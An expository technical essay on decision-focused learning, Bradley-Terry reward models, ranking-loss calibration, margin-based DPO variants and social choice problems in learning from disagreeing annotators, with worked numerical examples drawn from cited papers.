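### Fitting the model first or training on the decision

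A baker who loses 1 for each unsold loaf and 9 for each missed sale should bake enough to cover demand on 90 percent of days. She assumes demand follows an exponential distribution, whose only parameter is its mean, and can estimate that parameter in two ways. Estimate-then-optimize fits the distribution by maximum likelihood, which here means averaging past demand, and then computes the best quantity to bake, 2.3 times the average. Integrated estimation chooses the parameter whose resulting quantity would have cost least on past days, which here means baking the 90th percentile of past demand.

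If demand is exponential, both methods approach the right order. With n days of data and demand measured in multiples of its mean, the variance of the order is about 5.3/n for estimate-then-optimize and 9/n for integrated estimation. Regret near the optimum is proportional to the squared error of the order, so integrated estimation needs about 1.7 times as much data to match estimate-then-optimize. If demand is instead uniform between 0 and 100 loaves, the right order is 90, at an average cost of 45 a day. Integrated estimation approaches that order, while estimate-then-optimize approaches 115, which is more than she could ever sell and costs an average of 65 a day.

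*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proves that this pattern is general for smooth problems with nonlinear costs and large samples. When the model is well specified, the regret of both methods shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size, but estimate-then-optimize is at least as likely to stay below any given level of regret, because maximum likelihood has the smallest possible variance in large samples. When the model is misspecified, regret generally approaches a positive constant, which is never larger for integrated estimation than for estimate-then-optimize. A third method, which skips the model and picks the decision with the lowest average cost on past data, comes last in the well-specified case and first in the misspecified one, but it is hard to apply when the decision has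 to depend on features such as traffic.

For linear costs, as in routing, the gap can be wider. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) simulates a well-specified problem with one unknown threshold and between 32 and 2,048 observations. Regret fell roughly as 1/n with least squares and as n^(−2/3) with direct training on the decision. Least squares uses the size of every observed cost, while decision training can't distinguish thresholds that lead to the same decisions on the data. The paper's general result requires a limit on how often options nearly tie. Without that limit, both methods have a worst-case rate of n^(−1/2).

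Every model is at least slightly wrong, and the 2023 result reverses the ranking as soon as the model is wrong at all. Two later papers study how the ranking depends on the degree of misspecification. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, derive finite-sample bounds and find that fitting first can still be better when the model is nearly right. Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, compare the size of the misspecification with the sampling noise, which shrinks as 1/√n. Fitting first does better if the misspecification is much smaller than the noise, and integrated estimation does better if it is much larger. When the two are similar in size, fitting first has lower variance but higher bias, so either method can do better. Lan and colleagues also show that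 some kinds of misspecification barely affect the decision.

The better method can therefore change as data accumulate. Suppose the exponential model leads the baker to an order that is off by a tenth of mean demand, and the variances are roughly as before. Then fitting first is better for about the first 370 days, and integrated estimation is better after that.

Decision training also fits a predictor to one set of choices. Suppose roadworks slow the back road to 35 minutes, so the highway is always faster. Drivers who follow the steeper line still take the back road at traffic levels 2 and 3, with an average regret of 1 minute. Those who follow the least-squares line take it only at level 3, with an average regret of 0.25 minutes.

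### Known options and observed costs

The routing guarantees assume that the engineer knows the feasible set S in advance and later observes the full cost vector. Road sensors, for example, report the time on every road, including those a driver didn't take. The engineer can then compute the regret of any route on any past day, and so evaluate a predictor that would have chosen a different route. A driver who records only her own trips can't do this. If S is also uncertain, Liu explains that mean values are generally not enough to find the best decision. For example, a planner can't treat a bridge that is sometimes closed as 90 percent open.

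A developer who trains a chatbot on comparisons lacks this information. Each comparison shows which of two responses someone preferred, but not by how much, and gives no direct information about other responses a policy might give. The SPO and SPO+ losses require the best decision under the true costs, so the developer can't compute either.

An optimizer that picks the highest-scoring response has a regret of at most twice the largest error in any score, because the chosen response's score can be too high by at most that error and the best response's score too low by at most the same amount. This guarantee requires a limit on the error for every response, which a low average error doesn't provide. If a reward model scores 999 responses perfectly and overrates one other by 5 points, its mean squared error is only 0.025, but the optimizer will still pick the overrated response whenever that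 response's true reward is less than 5 points below the best.

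## Reward models fitted to comparisons with one true reward

If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model for a single true reward r*, comparisons can reveal the whole reward function, including how much higher one option's reward is than another's. This is the best case for a reward model, and it excludes populations whose members want different things.

Take one prompt and two responses, a and b. Let p be the probability that people choose a, and let d be the reward model's score for a minus its score for b. The expected logistic loss is

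−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)).

This loss is the negative log score of a forecaster who assigns probability σ(d) to a being preferred. The log score is strictly proper, so the expected loss is lowest only when σ(d) = p, which means d = log(p/(1 − p)). Under Bradley-Terry, this equals r*(a) − r*(b). With unlimited data and a class H that contains r*, training therefore recovers the true difference in reward for every pair that people compare.

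Before training reaches the minimum loss, the excess over that minimum equals the average KL divergence of the true choice probabilities from the predicted ones. By Pinsker's inequality, an excess of 0.005 means that the root-mean-square error in the predicted probabilities is at most 5 percentage points. The same error in probability can produce a much larger error in reward when one option is almost always chosen. Mistaking a 50 percent chance for 51 percent shifts the reward gap by 0.04, while mistaking 98 percent for 99 percent shifts it by 0.70.

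Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, prove an error bound for neural network reward models that contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that one response is preferred to the other. They conclude that annotators should compare responses with fairly similar rewards. But comparing very similar responses provides little information. When only the weight of a single feature is unknown, the information in a comparison is proportional to d²p(1 − p), where d is the gap between the two rewards. This peaks at a gap of 2.4, where the better response wins 92 percent of the time.

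### Which responses the comparisons connect

Suppose a, b and c have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. If people compare a with b and b with c, the developer learns that a's reward is 1 point higher than b's and b's is 1 point higher than c's. The reward of a must then be 2 points higher than that of c, although nobody compared a with c.

Learning how much better one response is than another requires a chain of comparisons linking them. If people compare only a with b and c with d, the developer learns the difference in reward within each pair but can't tell whether c is far better than a or far worse. As *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) notes, each connected group of items has its own free constant. Annotators rarely compare responses to different prompts, so the reward has a free constant for each prompt. This doesn't affect best-of-N or training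 with a KL penalty, because both compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. But the developer can't use the scores to tell whether a chatbot answered one question better than another.

Ford proved in 1957 that finite data give a finite, unique best fit only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other, according to *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026). If a and b are compared only once and a wins, the comparison connects them, but the fit keeps improving as a's fitted reward rises further above b's, so no finite gap is best.

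A response in a reward model's training set typically appears in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes. It had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, an average of more than 26,000 for each.

Developers get around this by fitting one function to all prompts and responses instead of a separate score for each response. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, point out that a shared function also predicts preferences between responses that nobody has compared. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) shows that if the reward is linear in known features, the comparisons can determine it even when the graph is disconnected.

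Comparisons can determine a feature's weight only if the feature varies within pairs. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of accuracy and length. If the two responses in every pair have the same length, any weight on length fits the data equally well. The reward model can then predict every comparison correctly and still give a very inaccurate score to a policy that starts writing longer answers.

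Recovering the true reward also depends heavily on the Bradley-Terry formula itself. Ten responses have 45 pairwise choice probabilities, and the formula gives all of them from nine differences in score.

### Getting only the order right

Sun and colleagues argue that developers need only a score that ranks responses in the same order as the true reward, a property they call order consistency. This is enough for best-of-N, because any increasing transformation of the reward keeps the same response on top.

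Ranking responses correctly isn't enough when an optimizer averages rewards. Suppose a chatbot has to use one style for all prompts. A cautious style always earns a reward of 1, while a bold style earns 3 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. Taking the square root of every reward preserves the order of the responses but lowers the bold style's average to 0.87, below the cautious style's 1. The scale of the reward also matters. The exponential loss, applied to score differences, recovers half the true reward, and training a policy on half the reward has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty.

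With unlimited data, the true order can be recovered if annotators are right more often than not on every pair, because it then matches their labels more often than any other order does. Sun and colleagues also give a guarantee for a model whose rate of agreement with the labels is known. It ensures that the model orders about 70 percent of pairs correctly if the model agrees with 99.5 percent of the labels and annotators are right at least 97 percent of the time on nearly every pair. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another far less often than that.

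A loss that is calibrated for a single pair can also fail when an item's score is used in several pairs. Suppose the true rewards of a, b and c are 1, 0.2 and 0, and people compare all three pairs equally often. Scores of 1, 0 and 0 minimize the hinge loss, so b and c tie, although people prefer b to c 55 percent of the time. The hinge loss pushes a's leads over b and c toward exactly 1, and if both leads are 1, b and c have equal scores. *Ranking with Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) cites a similar negative result by Uematsu and Lee for bipartite ranking, the task of placing good items above bad ones. The logistic loss avoids the problem under Bradley-Terry because the score differences that minimize it for each pair add up, so one set of scores can match them all.

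Sun and colleagues propose an even simpler method. They label each response as a winner or a loser, ignore which response it was compared with, and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label. They then use the classifier's score as the reward. This works if all responses are compared with equally strong alternatives. But suppose response a has a reward of 2 and is always compared with a response worth 3, while response b has a reward of 1 and is always compared with one worth 0. Then a wins 27 percent of the time and b wins 73 percent, so the classifier ranks b higher.

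In their experiments, both responses to a prompt came from the same language model, so the two were about equally strong. They used six language models and two of Anthropic's data sets, on helpfulness and harmlessness, and public reward models labeled the comparisons instead of human annotators. They judged each method by the quality of the response it picked from 500 candidates. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry reward models, except when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong.

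The simulated annotators in the tests of label noise chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so a misspecified model of choice can't explain the result. A correct model of choice therefore doesn't guarantee the best results from a finite sample, especially when the evaluation uses only the order of the scores.

Comparing responses to different prompts also helped, mainly when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality. But the simulated annotators scored all responses on one scale, whereas people might struggle to say whether a recipe is better than a poem.

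### Other models of choice

One way to justify the Bradley-Terry formula is to assume that each annotator perceives the true reward of a response plus a random error drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution. Normally distributed errors give Thurstone's 1927 model instead. Suppose responses a, b and c have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the difference between two errors is standard normal. In Thurstone's model, a then beats b 84.1 percent of the time, b beats c equally often, and a beats c 97.7 percent of the time. No Bradley-Terry scores reproduce all three percentages exactly, but if people compare the three pairs equally often, the best fit comes close, with 84.9 percent for the first two pairs and 96.9 percent for the third.

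Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DPO Unchained*, combine Savage's theory of proper losses with a much broader family of choice models. In this family,

P(a beats b) = F(u(a) − u(b)),

where u is a utility and F is any increasing function with F(z) + F(−z) ≤ 1. If the sum is below 1, people decline to choose the rest of the time. Zhou and colleagues derive this form from axioms about how choices between different pairs fit together.

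Their main theorem states that for every increasing choice function and every loss that increases with the loser's lead over the winner, some strictly proper loss connects the two. They conclude that developers can choose a training loss without committing to a model of choice, and that the loss needn't be convex.

The theorem guarantees less about recovery than it may seem to. A proper loss for a comparison has two parts, one for each possible winner. The theorem takes the developer's loss as one part and constructs the other. But in training, the developer applies the same loss to the winner's lead whichever response wins, so training doesn't use the constructed part unless the two parts match.

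For example, suppose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and let d be the reward model's score for a minus its score for b. The exponential loss used in training is e^d if b wins and e^(−d) if a wins. The corresponding proper loss is also e^d if b wins, but it is −d if a wins. If people prefer a 90 percent of the time, the average proper loss is lowest at d = 2.2, where the Bradley-Terry model gives a a 90 percent chance of winning. The average training loss is lowest at half that difference, d = 1.1.

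A fitted reward model can fail to recover even the order of the responses. The theorem covers the uncalibrated loss from Bartlett and colleagues that has a kink at zero. Minimizing that loss separately for each pair gives both responses the same reward when the preference between them is close. DPO avoids this problem because its logistic loss matches the Bradley-Terry model.

Zhou and colleagues tested three nonconvex losses against the exponential loss on a small language model. The nonconvex versions won 44.6, 54.5 and 53.0 percent of comparisons, averaged over two runs. These results show that nonconvex losses can work, but not that they are better than the exponential loss.

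### A pair that no model can separate

In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong argue that the standard losses fail for neural networks even when a true ranking exists. Their target is ranking error, the probability of putting the wrong response on top. The argument concerns model classes that meet three conditions:

- For any pair, some model in the class ranks it correctly.
- The class includes the zero function, which gives every response a score of zero.
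- For any ε above zero, there is a pair whose two scores differ by less than ε in every model of the class.

The paper calls the last condition equicontinuity, although it is weaker than the usual property of that name. Near-synonymous responses are the natural example. The theorem states that, under these conditions, any H-consistency bound that holds for all distributions must have Γ(t) ≥ 1 for every t ≥ 0. Ranking error can't exceed 1, so such a bound is useless.

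One pair is enough for the proof. Suppose people always prefer b to a, and no model in the class scores them more than 0.01 apart. The zero function has a logistic loss of log 2, or 0.693. The lowest loss any model in the class can reach is log(1 + e^(−0.01)), or 0.688, so the zero function is within 0.005 of the minimum. But it ties the pair, which the paper's convention counts as ranking a first, so its ranking error is 1. Some model in the class ranks the pair correctly, so the excess error is also 1. Any bound on excess error in terms of excess loss would therefore have to allow an excess error of 1 at an excess loss of 0.005. Using pairs with smaller gaps brings the excess loss as close to zero as we like, while the excess error stays at 1.

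The tie-breaking convention isn't essential, because a model that scored *a* higher by 0.01 would be plainly wrong and its excess loss would still be only 0.010.

The proof is correct, but the summary that accompanies *Mind the Gap* makes a stronger claim that is false for the logistic loss: that a model can appear perfect on the surrogate while ranking responses incorrectly. Every misranked or tied pair has a logistic loss of at least 0.693, so the ranking error is at most the average loss divided by 0.693, and an average loss near zero guarantees a low ranking error. In the example, the loss is close to the best achievable but no better than a coin toss would give, so a developer who looked at the loss itself would see that the model had learned nothing.

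The example also conflicts with the best case at the start of this section. If choices follow Bradley-Terry and the true reward belongs to H, the true rewards of a and b also differ by at most 0.01. People would then prefer b at most 50.25 percent of the time, and ranking the pair wrongly would add at most half a percentage point of error. Mohri and Zhong prove that the logistic loss has no minimizability gap in this case, so the classical regret bound applies to every model in H, and an excess loss of 0.005 limits the excess error to about 10 percentage points. The theorem allows any distribution, including one in which people have firm preferences that no model in H can express.

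The harm from such pairs depends on how common they are. *Ranking with Abstention* restores a useful bound by letting the model abstain, for a penalty, when two inputs are close together. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, Mao and colleagues found a ranking error of 8.33 percent without abstention. The losses they report at different abstention penalties imply an error rate of about 11 percent on the closest 7 percent of pairs, which is somewhat higher than the overall rate but far from the worst case.

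Mohri and Zhong also prove a positive result. If the data consist of finitely many pairs with fixed, compatible labels, and some model ranks them all correctly, then driving the logistic loss to zero drives the ranking error to zero. They assume that multiplying a model's scores by any positive number gives another model in the class. Such a class can't satisfy the conditions of the negative theorem, because multiplying a model's scores by 1,000 turns a gap of 0.005 between a pair's scores into a gap of 5. The two theorems therefore concern different classes, although the paper places language models in both. The positive result covers only the pairs in the data, and noisy labels violate its assumptions.

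### Adding a margin

Mohri and Zhong's remedy is to require a minimum gap γ between scores. Suppose every model in H separates every pair by at least γ, and for each pair some models reach exactly γ in either direction. DPO's loss is log(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the winner's lead. In the notation used earlier for H-consistency bounds, they show that

R(h) − R_H + M_R ≤ (S(h) − S_H + M_S)/(βγ).

The coefficient comes from the losses at a lead of γ and a deficit of γ, which differ by exactly βγ. If the minimizability gaps are zero, then with β = 0.1 and γ = 5, an excess loss of 0.01 means the excess error is at most 0.02.

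Hardly any neural network can meet this requirement. Suppose people prefer "Dear Sir" to "Hi mate" when the prompt asks for help with a job application, and the reverse when it asks about a text to a friend. If the model's scores change continuously as the prompt shifts from one case to the other, the difference between the two greetings' scores has to pass through zero. Mohri and Zhong acknowledge that the bound applies only to models that rank responses the same way for every prompt, or to models whose scores jump, such as decision trees.

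They therefore put the margin in the loss instead. The margin-shifted loss is φ(d − γ), so a correct ranking still has a substantial loss if the lead is below γ. For any decreasing loss, the ranking error then satisfies

R(h) ≤ S_γ(h)/φ(−γ),

where S_γ(h) is the average shifted loss. Rewritten as an H-consistency bound, this has an extra term for the margin that the models in H can't reach. In the one-pair example with β = 1 and γ = 1, the extra term is 0.994, and the bound still allows a ranking error of 1. The shifted loss hasn't solved the problem that motivated it.

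The inequality holds even without a margin (γ = 0), although the paper describes a margin as necessary for consistency. Adding a margin can even loosen the bound. If a class can rank every pair correctly with a reward difference of 2 but no more, the bound on the best-trained model's error is 18 percent with no margin and 24 percent with a margin of 1. A margin tightens the bound mainly when training stops well short of the minimum loss.

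Margins also distort the reward. Under Bradley-Terry choices, minimizing the logistic loss with γ = 1 on a single pair turns a true gap of 1 into 1.65 and a true gap of 2 into 2.88. The order stays the same, but the gaps no longer add up, since two gaps of 1.65 sum to 3.30 rather than 2.88. Zhou and colleagues justify a margin with a model of choice in which people sometimes decline to choose. With γ = 1, two equally good responses would each win 27 percent of the time and people would abstain the other 46 percent of the time, but most preference data sets don't record abstentions.

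### Margins that depend on the pair

A fixed margin makes little sense for two responses that mean the same thing. Mohri and Zhong's method, structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), makes the margin proportional to how far apart the responses are in meaning, as measured by a separate text-embedding model. They compared it with standard DPO and with SimPO, a variant that uses a fixed margin and no reference policy. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each method ranked correctly, averaged over five runs.

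| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, distinct responses | 76.6 | 78.0 | 79.0 |
| UltraFeedback, similar responses | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| DPO-Mix-7k, distinct responses | 77.4 | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| DPO-Mix-7k, similar responses | 72.7 | 73.3 | 74.6 |

The gains are consistent but mostly small, apart from the most ambiguous pairs. SA-DPO's responses beat standard DPO's 58.5 percent of the time when judged by PairRM, a model trained to compare responses. With 200 prompts, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points.

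These results support SA-DPO as a training method, but another of the paper's experiments counts against the theory behind it. Mohri and Zhong trained on 100 artificial pairs of near-synonymous responses. Standard DPO ended with a loss of 0.17 and SA-DPO with 0.003, which they interpret as evidence that standard DPO struggles with synonyms. But standard DPO separated the responses by about 1.7 points on average, and SA-DPO by about 6.3. Neither gap would have been possible if neural networks had to score near-synonyms almost equally.

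They also tested how well different losses enforce a margin of 1 on Anthropic's human comparisons. Final ranking accuracy was 71.6 percent with the logistic loss, 94.5 percent with a squared loss and 99.7 percent with a cubed hinge loss. Human labels are noisy enough that 99.7 percent agreement probably means the model had memorized them.

Ranking error is also an incomplete target because it counts all mistakes equally. Suppose one reward model misranks 10 percent of pairs, and the true rewards in each misranked pair differ by 0.05 points. Another model misranks only 1 percent of pairs, but the true rewards in those pairs differ by 5 points. Choosing the higher-scoring response from each pair loses an average of 0.005 points of true reward with the first model and 0.05 with the second, which is ten times as much.

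## Comparisons from people who disagree or err

If everyone shares one true reward and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, the logistic loss recovers that reward. But real comparisons come from people who want different things and sometimes make mistakes. The best ranking then depends on how we weigh conflicting judgments, and the training loss determines that weighting even if the developer hasn't thought about it.

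Web search researchers faced the problem well before chatbots. A search engine scores each page and sorts by score, and its training data contain conflicting preferences between pages. One natural target loss is pairwise disagreement, the share of comparisons that a ranking contradicts.

### Ranking losses that fail on easy data

Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010) proved in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* that finding the ranking with the least disagreement is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. Computers can minimize most convex losses efficiently, so if P ≠ NP, those losses are inconsistent for this target.

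More surprisingly, they showed that common convex losses fail when the best ranking is obvious. The following example uses numbers from one of their proofs.

| Pair | Share of all comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 25% | A always wins |
| A and C | 74% | A wins about two thirds (50 of the 74 points) |
| B and C | 1% | B always wins |

The order A, B, C contradicts 24 percent of the comparisons, the fewest of any order. But the scores that minimize the logistic loss put C 0.8 points below A and B 3.3 points below A, so C ranks above B. Hardly anyone compares B with C, so their scores depend mostly on how they do against A, and B always loses to A while C sometimes wins. Duchi and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the loss, every convex loss that adds up a penalty for each comparison fails on some data like these, and requiring a margin between scores doesn't prevent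 this.

Their remedy is a linear loss, the loser's score minus the winner's, plus a penalty on large scores. With a squared penalty, each item's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. For the table, this gives A 51, B −24 and C −27, which is the right order. They prove that this loss is consistent under a "low-noise" condition, which requires that whenever A leads B and B leads C, A's net lead over C is at least the sum of the other two leads. The table meets this condition, since 26 = 25 + 1. In a test on 100,000 movie ratings, the linear loss had a slightly lower weighted disagreement than the hinge and logistic losses. With the most training data, the figure was 0.461 for the linear loss and 0.474 for both of the others.

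In *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013) found a more general fix, which is to cancel opposing judgments before applying the loss. If 60 people prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, the loss counts a net 20 votes for A. An ordinary convex loss is then consistent as long as the net preferences contain no cycle. However, this requires many judgments of the same pair, and a chatbot developer usually has only one.

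### Cycles and convexity

Suppose a quarter of people rank A over B over C, and the rest say only that C is better than A. On balance, people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The rankings B-C-A and C-A-B tie for the least disagreement. Each contradicts an average of 0.5 judgments per person, while every other ranking contradicts at least 0.75.

Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari, in *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking*, used this example in 2012 to prove that no convex loss is calibrated for pairwise disagreement. A slight change in the data can make either B-C-A or C-A-B the unique best ranking, so a calibrated loss must come arbitrarily close to its minimum with scores that produce each one. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 for B, C and A produce the first ranking, and the same scores for C, A and B produce the second. If a convex loss is close to its minimum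 at both sets of scores, it is also close at every mixture of them. Two thirds of the way from the first set to the second, C has a score of 2/3 while A and B tie at −1/3. Breaking that tie at random produces C-B-A half the time, which isn't one of the best rankings. Other choices of scores have the same problem, because A and B must change places somewhere between the two sets.

The proof also works without a cycle of preferences, as with expected reciprocal rank, a measure of search quality that models a user reading down the list until a page satisfies her. Suppose 60 percent of people who search for "jaguar" want the car and 40 percent want the animal, and the engine has two pages about the car and one about the animal. The best list puts a car page first, the animal page second and the other car page last. Swapping the car pages gives an equally good list, but giving them equal scores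 would put them next to each other, which is worse. Average precision, another standard measure of search quality, has no convex calibrated loss either.

Targets avoid this problem if sorting items by a single average value is always optimal. Discounted cumulative gain, for example, adds up the relevance of each page, with less weight further down the list, so the order of two pages with the same average value doesn't matter. Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari (2013) derived regret bounds for targets of this type in *Calibration and Regret Bounds for Order-Preserving Surrogate Losses in Learning to Rank*. Duchi and colleagues showed that expected reciprocal rank also avoids the problem if each page's chance of satisfying the user is independent of the others'. According to Usunier and Calauzènes in *On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility*, if some convex method is consistent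 for a ranking target, so is a method based on regression.

Choosing the response with the highest average reward across users is an easy target in this sense if people report their rewards. Comparisons contain less information than reported rewards.

### A Bradley-Terry fit counts votes

Suppose 60 percent of people rank A over B over C, and 40 percent rank B over C over A. A beats both B and C 60 to 40, and everyone prefers B to C. The average win rates are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C.

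If the developer samples the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. The reward model ranks B first and predicts that A beats B 42 percent of the time, but the true figure is 60 percent.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this always happens. With evenly sampled pairs and a fully flexible model, the fitted scores rank responses by average win rate, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. The proof needs only the derivative of the loss. Let p(a, c) be the share of people who prefer a to c. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score r(a) is zero, so

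Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c),

where both sums run over every response c other than a. In other words, the fitted model gives each response the right total number of wins, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. Now add σ(r(a) − r(a)) = 1/2 to both sides. The left side becomes F(r(a)), where

F(t) = Σ σ(t − r(c)), summed over all responses.

F is the same increasing function for every response. A response with more total wins must therefore have a higher score.

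The result depends on sampling the pairs evenly. If the developer never compares B with C, scores that put A 0.41 points above both B and C fit the remaining data exactly, so A comes first. The result also depends on which responses are included. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40, so adding C changes the winner even though nobody ranks C first.

Voters can also gain by lying. If the 60 percent claim to prefer C to B, the win rates become 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, and the majority gets its favorite. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have the same incentive when they know their comparisons will train a model.

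### Strength of preference

Whether A or B is the better answer depends on how strongly people prefer one to the other, which the labels don't record. The table gives two sets of utilities that produce the same comparisons.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: the 60 percent | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Case 1: the 40 percent | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Case 1: average | 6.0 | 9.4 | 2.0 |
| Case 2: the 60 percent | 10 | 1 | 0 |
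| Case 2: the 40 percent | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Case 2: average | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

B has the highest average utility in case 1, and A has the highest in case 2. Any method that uses only the comparisons must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues use two responses and a population split in half to prove that no such method can always identify the response with the highest average utility.

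Instead of utility, the Borda count uses the share of responses that each person ranks below the one in question, averaged across people. Someone for whom a response is vital therefore counts no more than someone who slightly prefers it, if both rank it first. They illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on these users' comparisons removes the information, seriously harming the few who need it. But giving extra weight to strong preferences would let people with extreme views dominate.

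When people disagree, the fitted ranking still matches the ranking by average utility under mild conditions, provided that each person's deviation from the average is independent across responses and has the same distribution for every response. Pell Grants violate the same-distribution assumption because opinions about them vary far more than opinions about most other content.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean any unrecorded influence on a label, including the annotator's identity and instructions. In Anthropic's public comparison data, annotators judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both halves isn't given the standard used for each pair. The researchers tested such models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer from a chatbot. They also trained "distributional" reward models, which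 predict a range of scores for each response, and tried ranking responses pessimistically, by the first percentile of that range.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
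| Distributional, both, pessimistic score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The pessimistic score produces roughly half as many failures as the ordinary combined model and lowers helpfulness by two points. It works because jailbroken answers score well on one standard and poorly on the other. But it penalizes any response that people disagree about, which could again include information that a minority badly needs.

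### Axioms and distortion

Social choice theorists, who study voting rules, often judge a rule by axioms. Ge and colleagues did this for reward models in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). One of their axioms, pairwise majority consistency, requires the rule to choose a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one is available. The Bradley-Terry fit above breaks this axiom because it puts B first, even though A-B-C agrees with every majority.

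Another axiom, Pareto optimality, requires ranking a above b if everyone prefers a to b. The Borda count always satisfies it, but Ge and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry and a broad family of similar methods can violate it when the reward must be a linear function of features.

Suppose everyone likes accuracy a little, while 80 percent of people strongly like formality and 20 percent strongly dislike it. Half of the comparisons are between responses that differ by 1 point of formality. In the other half, one response has 3 more points of formality and 2 more of accuracy. People split 80–20 on both, so both score gaps should be log 4, or 1.39. The only linear reward that produces these gaps has a weight of 1.39 on formality and −1.39 on accuracy. The negative weight on accuracy offsets the larger difference in formality, which didn't change the split. Even if 5 percent of the comparisons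 are between responses that differ only by 1 point of accuracy, and everyone chooses the more accurate one, the best-fitting weight on accuracy is still about −0.49. Ge and colleagues construct a different rule that satisfies both axioms.

*Distortion of AI Alignment*, by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, measures how much worse a bad choice is, which axioms do not. It assumes that each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses a over b with probability σ(k(u(a) − u(b))), a Bradley-Terry formula based on their own utilities. A larger k means more consistent choices. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any policy could achieve to the average utility of the learned policy.

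For example, let k = 10. For 5% of users, response a has a utility of 1 and response b has a utility of 0. For the rest, b has a utility of 0.011 and a has a utility of 0. Slightly more than half of all choices favor b, although its average utility is only 0.010, compared with 0.05 for a. Near a tie, each unit of utility shifts the choice probability by k/4, but even the strongest preference can shift it by only 1/2. Weak preferences can therefore count k/2 times as much per unit of utility as strong ones, or 5 times as much in this example.

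Gölz and colleagues prove that a distortion of about k/2 is the best any method can guarantee when k is large. Training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning can produce a distortion of about k, as can DPO, even when the policy can move any distance from the reference policy. With a limit on KL divergence, the distortion of both methods can grow exponentially in k or be unbounded, depending on how the developer samples pairs. *Mind the Gap* summarizes the result as showing that DPO effectively acts as a Borda count.

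Shirali and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, ask what extra information would let developers train for the average reward across types of user. If one person of each type labels every pair, a simple consistent method is to discard the pairs on which the types disagree and fit the rest. With two types whose reward gaps between a and b are d₁ and d₂, both choose a with probability σ(d₁)σ(d₂), and both choose b with probability σ(−d₁)σ(−d₂). The ratio of these probabilities is e^(d₁ + d₂), so the log-odds among unanimous pairs are twice the average reward gap.

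This wastes a lot of data, because ten types who are each close to indifferent will all agree on only about one pair in 500. Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss that trains the policy directly on comparisons is both consistent and sample-efficient in this setting.

### Nash equilibrium or Borda count

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which drops the single score and has two policies compete to produce the response people prefer. At equilibrium, neither can improve, and the resulting policy wins at least half the time against every response. In the 60–40 example, it always answers A. If three equal groups rank A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, it gives each response a third of the time.

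Winning half the time against every response is enough for the k/2 guarantee. Let s be one user's utility for the policy's response and t the same user's utility for the response with the highest average. For all s and t between 0 and 1,

σ(k(s − t)) − 1/2 ≤ (k/4)s − ½ tanh(k/2) t.

The policy wins at least half the time, so the average of the left side is at least zero. The average of t is therefore at most k/(2 tanh(k/2)) times the average of s, and tanh(k/2) is close to 1 unless k is small. This bound isn't guaranteed for a Borda winner, which can lose to the best response and still have the highest average win rate because it easily beats bad ones.

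The argument for keeping Borda uses the same 60–40 example. The equilibrium policy gives 40 percent of people their last choice every time, while B is nobody's last choice. In case 1 of the utility table, switching from B to A lowers average utility from 9.4 to 6. The distortion guarantee covers the worst case, but a compromise that nearly everyone finds acceptable may do better in ordinary cases.

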